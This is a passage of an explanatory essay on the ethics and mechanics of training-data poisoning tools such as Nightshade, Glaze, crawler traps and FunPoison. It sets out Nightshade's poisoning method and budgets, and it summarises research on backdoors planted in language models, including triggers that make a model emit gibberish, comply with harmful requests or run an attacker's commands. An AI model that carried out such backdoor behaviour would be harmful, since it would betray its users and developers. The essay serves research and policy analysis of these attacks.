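# Dual-use decisions for researchers who build tools that sabotage AI training

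## What these tools are and what their makers must decide

Tools that sabotage AI training alter pictures, text or other data so that a model trained on them goes wrong in a chosen way. Artists are their best-known users. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, lost several would-be clients on her waiting list to AI-generated images, often in a style close to her own. According to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, she now runs each new picture through two free programs, Nightshade and then Glaze, before posting it, which can take hours per image. The result looks almost the same to viewers, though Zakuga can sometimes see the changes.

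Suppose an AI company later downloads that picture and its caption without Zakuga's permission, and trains an image generator on them along with millions of others. Probably nobody at the company looks at the picture. Its altered pixels push the model towards getting her style wrong (Glaze) or drawing the pictured object incorrectly (Nightshade). One picture won't matter much to a large model, but a few hundred aimed at the same concept might. The computer scientists who wrote the two programs therefore had to think about harm, testing and publication in ways that the makers of a watermark do not.

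### How a model learns from scraped pictures

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and downloads what it finds. Developers of image generators want pictures paired with the short descriptions in web pages' code. One widely used collection, LAION, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion pages. Shan, Cryan and colleagues note in *Glaze* (2023) that the people who compile such collections typically remove very short or badly matched captions and little else, so copyrighted art stays in.

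The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training roughly involves two components. The feature extractor reduces a picture *x* to a shorter list of numbers, Φ(*x*), which describes its features. The generator *G* reads the caption *s* and predicts those features, *G*(*s*). The training program then adjusts the weights of *G* to bring *G*(*s*) closer to Φ(*x*), and repeats this over the whole collection. Later, when a user types a prompt, *G* produces features and a decoder turns them into a picture. Everything the model learns about the word "dog" therefore comes from pictures with "dog" in the caption. The tools exploit a weakness in the feature extractor, where a change to the pixels that a person barely notices can change Φ(*x*) greatly.

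Training a general-purpose model, or base model, from scratch is expensive. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, put the computing cost of the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion at about 600,000 dollars. Developers therefore often continue training an existing model on newly collected data, so a picture posted today can still affect a model released last year. Fine-tuning is a much smaller operation, in which someone trains a finished base model a little further on a narrow set of examples. As few as 20 works by one artist are enough to imitate that artist's style, and in the tests for the Glaze paper this took about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A fault in a base model affects everyone who uses it, while a fault in a fine-tuned copy mostly affects the person who made it and anyone they share it with.

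### Why asking crawlers to stay away is not enough

A website owner can publish a text file, robots.txt, that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but the file cannot enforce these rules. The technical standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". In December 2025, a US court likewise compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign when it dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI's crawler had circumvented a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, points out that the ruling concerns a single statute. Whether US law obliges crawlers to obey on some other ground is still open.

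Many crawlers obey robots.txt. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up their own websites and monitored which crawlers visited. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected the file, but ByteDance's did not. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a measurement study, found that bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter.

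Artists are also poorly equipped to use the file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it.

European law goes further than American law here. The EU lets developers mine web content unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such opt-outs. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million reachable sites in five countries and found that the share with opt-outs ranged from only 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Website platforms and hosting companies had set many of those by default, so neither the presence nor the absence of an opt-out reliably shows what a site's owner wants.

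In January 2024 the Nightshade team called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). That complaint is weaker now, at least against the largest companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that on 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a shared robots.txt instruction against AI training, and that Anthropic had begun building support for it. The instruction was still a draft, and none of the four companies had implemented it.

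Opt-outs would not fully protect artists even if every large company obeyed them. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, observes that an opt-out covers the original file or site but not copies elsewhere. It also doesn't stop someone from saving twenty paintings by hand and fine-tuning a model at home. Artists could stop posting, but more than 95% of those in the Glaze survey show their work online, and many of them find customers that way.

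### The kinds of tool

*Data poisoning* means putting altered or false examples in training data so that the resulting model behaves differently. It is called *protective poisoning* when the data's owner, or someone acting for the owner, does it to prevent or deter use without consent.

The mildest version is the *style cloak*, a faint change to an artwork that hinders a model from learning the artist's style. Glaze, a tool that makes these cloaks, shifts a picture's features towards another style, so that a realistic charcoal portrait looks to the model more like a Jackson Pollock. It is aimed mainly at people who fine-tune a model on one artist's work. Its makers at the University of Chicago acknowledge on their page that it gives little or no protection to styles that base models already contain, such as Van Gogh's.

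Nightshade targets the base model. It gives a picture of a dog the features of, say, a cat but leaves the caption unchanged. A model trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when people ask for dogs. An attack's *poison budget* is the number or share of altered examples it needs to work. Earlier attacks on image classifiers often needed 5% to 20% of the training set, which is impractical when the set holds billions of images. Shan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 pictures to corrupt a then-current model's output for a single prompt, because any one concept makes up so little of the training data (about 0.1% for "dog").

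An attacker may prefer a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen word, phrase or pattern, called the *trigger*. Nightshade has no trigger, and the fault it causes appears with ordinary prompts.

A *crawler trap* is a set of generated web pages that wastes the time of scraping programs or feeds them worthless text. The internet company Cloudflare offers one called Labyrinth. *Model sabotage* is damage to a model through its weights, training code or training run rather than its data. For example, some earlier attacks on image generators required the attacker to change the formula that scores the model's errors during training, but an artist with a website does not have that access.

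False pages can also mislead a chatbot without any training, because many chatbots look up web pages while they answer. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, summarises the definition of training behind the new opt-out as modifying a model's learned parameters, which excludes using a page to answer a question. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for look-ups. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports data showing that the look-up crawler reaches sites whose owners have disallowed it.

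A false web page that a chatbot looks up affects the answers that draw on it until the page disappears or the chatbot picks a better source, whereas a model trained on poisoned pages keeps its fault even after all of those pages are gone. The two problems can overlap slightly, because a company that trains on its users' conversations may take in text that the chatbot looked up. But an experiment in which a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood from a web page is not evidence that anyone has poisoned its training, and reviewers should check whether an author measured the effect of looking up a page or of training on it.

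### Why dual use is sharper here

A *dual-use* tool has both a legitimate use and a harmful one. Many computer security tools are dual-use. For example, a program that finds unprotected servers helps both their owners and attackers. But the benefit can usually outlast the danger. Once a researcher shows how to break into a piece of software and the vendor fixes it, the demonstration is harmless and users are safer.

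Protective poisoning has no such ending, because damage to the model, or the threat of it, protects the artist. If AI companies repair the weakness, both the attacker's method and the artist's stop working.

Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago work with Heather Zheng, has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in a packed lunch to stop colleagues stealing it, a line that The Week's *Nightshade* repeats. The comparison works for deterrence, because the sauce deters only if it burns. It works less well for who is harmed, because a thief eats the stolen lunch himself, while a company that trains on poisoned pictures provides the resulting model to customers who took nothing.

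The Nightshade team's stated goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data costly enough that companies would rather pay for a licence. This goal is coherent, because a company that fears poison may clean its data or buy licensed data, and then no model breaks. But companies have reason to fear poison only because a careless company really would end up with a damaged model.

The research papers are fairly open about the tools' dual use. The Nightshade paper calls its method an "attack" and its user an "attacker", then proposes the method as a defence for content owners. Shan presents the whole programme as reframing attack methods as defences for users. The attacker needs an open-source image model and a way to get captioned pictures into a training set, which the paper describes as feasible for typical internet users. An artist could meet those requirements, and so could somebody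 with a grudge against a company or a public figure.

### From Fawkes to Nightshade

The Chicago group started with Fawkes (2020), which makes small changes to personal photographs so that a face-recognition model trained on them fails to recognise the person. The worry at the time was companies such as Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion photos without telling the people in them.

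Then Kim Van Deun, a digital fantasy artist, wrote to ask whether something similar could protect art. At first Zhao did not see why art needed protection, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Image generators soon made the reason clear. The group began work on Glaze in December 2022 and released it in March 2023, and a browser version, WebGlaze, followed in August. The Glaze paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Nightshade came out in January 2024.

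Glaze reached five million downloads in 21 months and later almost seven million. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that the two art tools together had almost nine million by June 2025. These figures show demand better than use, because one person may download several versions, WebGlaze users don't need to download the program, and download counts don't show how many altered pictures ended up in a training set.

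### The decisions, in order

Anyone who builds another tool of this kind will face the same decisions as the Chicago group, in roughly this order.

1. Whom may the tool damage? A style cloak mainly frustrates the person who fine-tunes on the cloaked work. Poison in a base model also reaches *bystanders*, meaning anyone harmed by a damaged model who did not take the data, such as an ordinary user. This comes first because later precautions can do little to narrow a design that spreads its damage widely.

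2. How should the researcher test it? Poisoning a private copy of an open model harms no outsider. Commercial services are more realistic, and the Chicago group tried Fawkes and Glaze against several, but other people own those services and depend on them.

3. Does it protect anyone? A *removal tool* is software that detects or strips protective changes so that a developer can train on the data after all. Researchers at Cambridge and two other universities built one, LightShed, that works on both Glaze and Nightshade. If the protection fails, there is nothing to weigh against the harm.

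4. How likely is misuse? The relevant quantity is *counterfactual uplift*: how much more an attacker can do because of a publication than they could have done without it. A frightening method may add very little if an equally good one is already public.

5. Whom should the researcher tell, and when? *Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. The practice comes from software security, where a fix is normally the whole point. Here a fix may switch off the protection.

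6. What should the researcher release? The paper, the working program, the source code and the altered data are separate things. Glaze is free but its code is closed, which the team at the University of Chicago justifies as a way to make life harder for people trying to defeat it. Another possibility is *controlled access*, giving code or data only to people who ask and meet stated conditions. WebGlaze applies the same idea to a service, with free invitations for human artists who do not use generative AI.

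7. How should the researcher answer reviewers? Conference reviewers and ethics committees often arrive when most of the other choices are already fixed. A university board reviewed and approved the artist surveys for Glaze, for instance. Approval of a survey covers the people who take part in it, and leaves open what the finished tool may do to people who later use a damaged model.

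## Comparing a protective tool with a backdoor attack

A researcher needs to know what a tool would do if someone else used it before deciding whom it may damage or how much of it to publish. One way to learn this is to keep the method fixed, replace the owner's goal with an attacker's, and check which parts still work. The parts that matter are what fault the tool teaches the model, when the fault appears, how the altered data avoids detection, how many altered examples are needed, and who ends up with the damaged model. Nightshade is a good test case because its published design is detailed and can be compared with a large backdoor experiment from October 2025.

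### How Nightshade makes a poisoned picture

Nightshade depends on the scarcity of training data for any single word. Shan and colleagues measured this scarcity by counting the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-picture subset of LAION. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than about 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. To change what a model draws for one word, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures for that word and its near-synonyms.

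The team first tried plain mislabelling, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This worked, but it took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept and was easy to catch. Software that scores how well a caption fits its picture found 89% of the mislabelled pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. An adapted version of Glaze hardly helped, since it still needed about 800 pictures.

Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when people ask for dogs. Nightshade first measures how close each available caption is to the word "dog" and samples at random from the closest ones. A caption that is almost entirely about a dog concentrates its influence on that concept, while a caption about a picnic with a dog and two bicycles spreads its influence over several. The random sampling makes it harder for a developer to regenerate the same poison and search for it.

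Next, the program uses an open image generator to produce photos of a cat. These *anchor images* show typical cats as the model already represents them. Ordinary photographs vary so much that their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out. Poison images built on anchor images shift the weights in a consistent direction, so a small set can be more effective than a larger, more varied one.

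Finally, the program takes the real dog picture that belongs to each caption and changes its pixels until its features resemble those of an anchor cat. It looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*a*)‖² + α · max(*L*(δ) − *p*, 0)

Here *x* is the original dog picture, δ is the change to its pixels, *x* + δ is the picture that goes online, and *a* is the anchor image. Φ is the feature extractor described earlier, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. The first term is the squared distance between the lists for *x* + δ and *a*, so it would be zero if the altered dog picture had exactly the cat's features. *L*(δ) approximates how visible the change is to a person, and *p* is the most visibility the user will accept. The second term is zero up to that limit and grows beyond it, and α sets how steeply it grows.

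A model that trains on such pairs learns cat features for the word "dog", although a person still sees dogs with dog captions. The caption-checking software also does worse, finding only 47% of Nightshade's pictures while again wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

### What the tests found

The results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover four image generators of that time. The researchers trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on new pictures mixed with poisoned ones. They attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They used an automatic classifier and 185 human raters to check whether the poisoned models' images still matched the prompts.

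The attack succeeded roughly 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures per concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200. With around 100, the substitute object was usually obvious. Even the pictures that counted as correct were often poor. One showed a dog with six legs, and with 50 poisoned pictures in the training data, raters considered only 20% of these correct pictures usable.

"Success" in these figures means that the picture did not show the requested concept. If the prompt asks for a dog and the attack is meant to produce a cat, a mangled dog that the classifier labels a bear counts as much as a perfect cat. This measure suits an artist who wants the model to fail, but an attacker who wants one particular wrong picture would probably succeed somewhat less often.

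Artists can't see inside a company's model, so the team also made poison with one model and tested it on another. With 200 pictures per concept, success rates ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when both models were the same. Poison that works across models helps artists, but it equally helps outside attackers, who can't see inside the model either.

The damage also spreads to related concepts, an effect the paper calls bleed-through. The researchers added 100 poisoned pictures for one concept to Stable Diffusion XL's training data and sorted other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the model's representation of words.

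| Concepts tested | Share of pictures that failed to show the concept |
|---|---|
| The poisoned concept | 85% |
| The 5 nearest concepts | 76% |
| The next 13 | 69% |
| The next 52 | 22% |
| About 1,900 others | 5% |

An unpoisoned model also fails up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no real damage. Poison aimed at "dog" also affects prompts that say "puppy" or "husky" instead, which the team counts as an advantage. The effect extends to associated concepts as well as words with similar meanings. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" spoiled requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, but not requests for Van Gogh's style.

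Further training on clean pictures weakened the attack only slowly. It still succeeded 84% of the time after a model that had learned from 500 poisoned pictures was trained on 200,000 additional clean ones.

### How much poison it takes

Making one poisoned picture took 94 seconds on average on a desktop graphics card. A hundred pictures would therefore take about 2.6 hours on one card, which is practical for both an artist and an attacker.

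But the figure of 100 pictures depends heavily on the setting. In the main tests, the developer was updating a finished model with 100,000 new pictures. If "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, the update would contain about 100 clean dog pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would make up half of the new dog pictures. The model had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, but the recent ones evidently had more influence.

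When the researchers trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures the attack needed rose in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, where "dog" would account for roughly 600,000 pictures, the attack would need about 12,000 poisoned ones, which would take 313 GPU-hours to make. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a model trained on a million pictures and could be well off. Still, a reviewer who reads "fewer than 100 samples" should ask how much clean data on the same concept the model was learning from at the time.

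Wrecking the whole model takes much more work. The team poisoned more and more concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each. At 250 concepts, the model produced visibly worse pictures even for prompts that nobody had targeted, such as "seashell". A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, on a scale where random noise gets 0.20. This took 25,000 poisoned pictures, or about 650 GPU-hours.

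The poison's share of the training data is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the number of clean pictures in the update. The main text's figure of 100,000 would make the poison a fifth of the mix, while the appendix's 50,000 would make it a third. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch took 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 poisoned pictures alongside a million clean ones, a little under 5% of the total. None of these shares is far below the 5% to 20% that older attacks on image classifiers often needed. Nightshade's real advance is spoiling single concepts with few poisoned pictures, and claims that a few artists could bring down an entire model go beyond the evidence.

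### A backdoor from 250 documents

The best comparison comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a very large model. The paper tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

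The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produces gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

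The researchers tested for the backdoor by giving each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measuring the *perplexity* of its output, which is high when the words are improbable. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a twentyfold difference that barely affected the result.

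Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to answer "Michael" in German. Surprisingly, over a wide range of poison budgets, the model learned to do this only if its training set also contained clean examples. With 100,000 clean examples, it learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Researchers therefore have to measure the number needed for each task, even if it stays nearly constant as the clean data grows, and 250 has no special status.

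The main experiment has several limits. Gibberish is an easy and fairly harmless behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models trained from scratch did not go through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The researchers also placed the documents in the training set themselves. An outsider would have to get them collected and past the company's filters, which Anthropic considers the attacker's main difficulty.

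More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into a software agent with clean post-training. A backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command survived and was stronger in larger models, but it was much weaker with less poison. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. This backdoor was much less reliable than the one in the gibberish experiment, despite using ten times as many documents. Serious backdoors can evidently survive post-training, but the gibberish experiment's figure of 250 documents should not be cited as the number needed to create one.

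Competition from clean data probably explains why Nightshade needed more poisoned samples as the clean dataset grew, while the backdoor did not. Every clean picture of a dog pulls the model back towards the correct image of a dog. Almost no clean documents contain the backdoor's trigger, so almost nothing teaches the model to treat it normally. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tests it against the other's data.

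It also fits what happens when poison has no particular target. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* are positive fitted values that vary with model size and training time. Under this rule, a fixed amount of corrupted text does less damage as the amount of clean text grows.

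### Crawler traps

That rule matters for crawler traps, because some of their makers hope to damage models with junk. The best-known trap is Nepenthes, an open-source program by a pseudonymous developer. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that the program generates links that always lead back into the trap, so a crawler that follows them never runs out of pages. In a description quoted by OSnews, the developer says that the same address always returns the same page, which makes the pages look like stored files, and that the server answers slowly to waste the crawler's time. The owner can also switch on "Markov babble", text generated by choosing each word from those that tend to follow the previous few. The developer hopes this will speed up model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-made text.

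A related program, iocaine, leaves out the delay and only makes garbage. The website's front-end server sends the garbage to AI crawlers and the normal pages to everyone else.

Cloudflare made a gentler choice with AI Labyrinth. According to its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), the service adds hidden links to a customer's pages and shows them only to suspected scrapers. The links lead to AI-generated pages on scientific topics unrelated to the customer's site. The pages are meant to be accurate because Cloudflare wanted to avoid spreading misinformation, and Cloudflare also marks them so that search engines don't index them. A visitor who goes four links deep is almost certainly a bot, since a human would be unlikely to go that far, so Cloudflare adds it to its list of known offenders. If some of this text ended up in a training set, it would add nothing useful, but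 it would not add false information either.

Crawlers download this material in bulk. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a website for a fictitious company with a practically endless archive and let bots in without slowing them down. In five months the site served a billion requests, including about 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. This shows that traps can waste a lot of bandwidth, but not that any page got past the companies' filters into a training set or made a model worse.

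Still, some versions of a trap can do harm. If a server can show crawlers one page and people another, its owner can publish babble or carefully chosen text that no human visitor will notice. Cloudflare limits this risk by writing the decoy pages itself, but Iocaine's users run their own servers and can serve whatever they like.

### FunPoison: code that runs but teaches badly

Programmers who alter their work to deter AI training have a problem that artists don't, because the code still has to work. An earlier method, CoProtector, mostly broke the code it altered and discouraged training only when it altered the whole dataset. In April, *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented FunPoison, which inserts short fragments that compile, run and don't affect the program's results. The intended victim is someone who fine-tunes a code-writing model on the dataset without permission.

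The fragments do nothing when a computer runs the program, but a language model in training learns to predict every token, including those in the fragments. The model then writes similar fragments into its own answers. In one test, 415 of the 435 answers that contained a telltale pattern failed.

The researchers took 100,000 Java functions, poisoned 10% of them and fine-tuned several models. The small model DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 31% of the test problems on the first try before fine-tuning, 38% after fine-tuning on clean code and 20% after fine-tuning on the poisoned code. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the poison lowered the result from 31% to 23%. The same poison fragments did no harm at 10% when the team put them in branches of the code that can never run. Training doesn't run any of the code, so the difference probably comes from the text around each fragment, which marks a dead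 branch as separate.

Apache Commons Lang, a widely used software library, still passed all 57,764 of its tests after the team poisoned 191 of its 1,908 functions.

At a 10% poisoning rate, FunPoison suits someone who owns a whole dataset. A single programmer with a few projects online could not poison nearly that much of a general training set. The researchers tested only code generation in Java, and they leave training from scratch as an open question.

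Xiao and colleagues call dataset poisoning dual-use and describe it as "defensive" only when it is used against unauthorised training. They recommend that owners disclose the poisoning in the dataset's documentation and give authorised users a clean copy that they can verify with signed file lists or digital fingerprints. They advise against using FunPoison by default in collaborative open-source projects or in datasets meant for unrestricted training.

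This is good advice. Disclosure has little downside for the owner, since a warning deters at least as well as a hidden trap, and it gives honest users a chance to stay away. But the program cannot enforce the stated limits, because it cannot check whether the person running it owns the code or whether the people who will train on that code lack permission.

### What carries over to an attacker

The table compares the methods. Their budgets come from different models and tasks, so they indicate rough scale but can't be used to rank the methods.

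| | Nightshade | Backdoor tested by Souly and colleagues | Crawler traps | FunPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wrong pictures for a chosen concept | Gibberish on cue | Wasted crawling; in some versions, worse models | No gain from fine-tuning on the code |
| Trigger | None | A chosen phrase | None | None |
| Stealth | Pictures look almost unchanged; the fault shows in normal use | Gibberish is plain in the documents; the fault stays hidden until the trigger appears | AI Labyrinth hides its links from people | Code works as before; the model does worse on ordinary tests |
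| Budget | About 100 pictures per concept in an update; about 2% of related clean pictures from scratch | 250 documents, for models of up to 13 billion parameters | Unknown for damage to models; general damage depends on the share of junk | 10% of the dataset |
| Scope | Anyone who asks for the concept or a related one | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Mainly the crawler's operator | Whoever fine-tunes on the dataset, and their users |

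Several parts of Nightshade would be useful to a backdoor attacker. Artists using Nightshade and backdoor attackers both put data on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it, although attackers have other routes, such as buying an expired domain that a dataset still links to. Both need each example to pass inspection, which Nightshade achieves for images by pairing a matching caption with a nearly invisible change. They can also prepare their poison on an open model and expect it to work on others, and both benefit from a narrow target with little clean data to compete against. Removal tools such as LightShed weaken the concealment for artists and attackers alike.

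A backdoor has to stay hidden, so it must leave the model's normal behaviour intact, or the developer will notice and retrain. Nightshade's formula includes nothing to preserve normal behaviour, and bleed-through disrupts it. The pixel method also doesn't transfer easily to text, because nobody can change a word by an amount too small to see. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a chatbot would learn little from Nightshade's program that the language-model papers don't already provide.

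Protective tools avoid triggers because the damage they do has to be visible in normal use. A model that breaks only when someone types a secret phrase doesn't deter the company that trained it, since its customers will never type the phrase.

But an attacker may not need a trigger. Nightshade takes two concepts as input, one to spoil and one to put in its place. The method doesn't account for ownership or consent, so it works the same whether the first concept is an artist's own subject or a rival company's product. An attacker could reuse every part of the tool for this kind of misuse, including the finished program, to the extent that it lets users choose the concepts.

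A backdoor is also harder to distinguish from an ordinary fault when the targeted concept is rare. If the tool targets a name that few people type, most users and routine tests will never encounter the fault, and the name works much like a trigger. Rare concepts also have the least clean data for the poisoned data to outweigh. So when a paper cites the lack of a trigger as evidence that its tool is safe, a reviewer should ask which concepts users can target and how rare those can be.

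## Deciding whom the tool may damage

Pictures altered with Nightshade can spoil a concept for everyone who uses the resulting model. The artist therefore needs a justification that covers those people as well as the company that took the pictures. The usual case for protective poisoning goes roughly like this:

1. The company took the data without the owner's consent.
2. Lawful remedies are too slow, or there are none.
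3. The damage falls on the company that took the data.
4. The damage is in proportion to the wrong.
5. So the owner may poison the data.

The claim about whom the tool will damage is the weakest, and a researcher can do the most to strengthen it while still designing the tool.

*Obfuscation* (2015), by the privacy scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, defends people who add misleading data to frustrate surveillance. One example is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a person's real searches among random ones. Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the complaints that this is dishonest, wastes resources, free-rides on other users and pollutes data. Their answer depends on whether the user's goal is just, whether a less harmful method would work, and who is harmed. The question of who is harmed matters more for tools that sabotage training, because poison in a base model changes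 a product that strangers use, while random searches mainly make one person's profile less accurate.

### Consent

Owners may object to the copying of their work or to how the copier uses it. Tori Noble, writing in Techdirt in June 2026, defends scraping public pages as a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists and watchdog groups scrape to investigate discrimination, and the Internet Archive scrapes to preserve old versions of websites. An artist can accept these uses and still object when a company uses her pictures to train a generator that competes with her.

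Poisoned data can reach people whatever they plan to use it for. The public web archive Common Crawl, for example, supplies researchers as well as AI developers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from a poisoning service and two crawler traps in the archive's crawls from the first half of 2026. A linguist who downloads those documents hasn't taken anyone's work to build a generator. An altered picture does little harm to such a researcher, because it still looks right, but false text may ruin the data.

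A refusal also has to be visible. Many owners who object to training have never posted an opt-out, so a company that looks for one, finds none and trains on their work isn't ignoring a stated wish. Owners who poison their work should therefore publish a machine-readable refusal, which takes little effort and lets companies that comply avoid the damage.

### Lawful remedies and unequal power

The Nightshade paper justifies the tool by citing what it calls power asymmetry. Content owners can only ask AI companies to respect an opt-out, and lawsuits and regulation are slow. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that larger companies have promised to obey robots.txt, but argue that smaller ones have no incentive to.

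In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) make a more general version of this argument. Most proposals for fairer algorithms rely on the company that runs the system to adopt them, which is little help if the company profits from the harm. They instead propose "protective optimization technologies", tools that let affected people change a system's behaviour from outside. For example, Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to make the system raise fares. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), all listed at Google DeepMind, study "technologies of resistance" that would restore control to people whose data others collect.

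Unequal power between copyright owners and AI developers is a weaker justification for poisoning than it seems. The Nightshade paper names Disney as a possible user, which could poison its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other owners to poison the concept "mermaid". Disney can afford to sue, while the developers least able to filter out poison are probably small companies, universities and hobbyists. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a related point about hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. These institutions have little reason to scrape fantasy art, but they might well use public text or code.

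Poisoned data can also stay online after its owners no longer need the protection. If the large companies carry out their October promise to honour a shared opt-out, owners will have less reason to poison data against them. But poisoned pictures posted in 2024 will still be online, and a website may later license its whole archive to a paying company. Owners should at least keep clean originals to give to licensed buyers.

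Three researchers at Monash University argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience, even where it is illegal, if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. Their essay for The Conversation, republished by Stuff as *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), compares poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. It also quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device of a constitutional system.

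Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines civil disobedience narrowly, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. The people who commit it accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks openly refused to give up her bus seat, and the police arrested her. Most people who poison training data do it secretly, partly because poison works better when nobody knows where it is. An artist who announces that the pictures on her site are poisoned comes closer to the definition, but if altering her own pictures is legal, it isn't civil disobedience and doesn't need to be justified as such.

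Another of the essay's precedents, in which hotel workers put salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute, fits better. Guests drink salty coffee, and the hotel loses their business. The workers sabotage the hotel by harming bystanders, which seems tolerable mainly because the guests suffer so little.

### Who bears the damage

A defender of Nightshade can fairly hold the company responsible for harm to its users, since it took the pictures, trained on them and sold the result. The company could also have avoided the harm more easily than anyone else by respecting artists' refusals and testing its model. But the poisoner can be responsible too, because they foresee the harm and the deterrent depends on it.

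How much this matters depends on what the model gets wrong. A user who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat loses a little time and perhaps a few cents. False text can do much more harm, and the evidence for this comes from three different situations.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error to the AI combining its sources badly. Some of the false material came from a Reddit group that invents stories for AI models to absorb. So activists' text does reach ordinary people, although the AI probably looked it up while answering rather than learning it in training.

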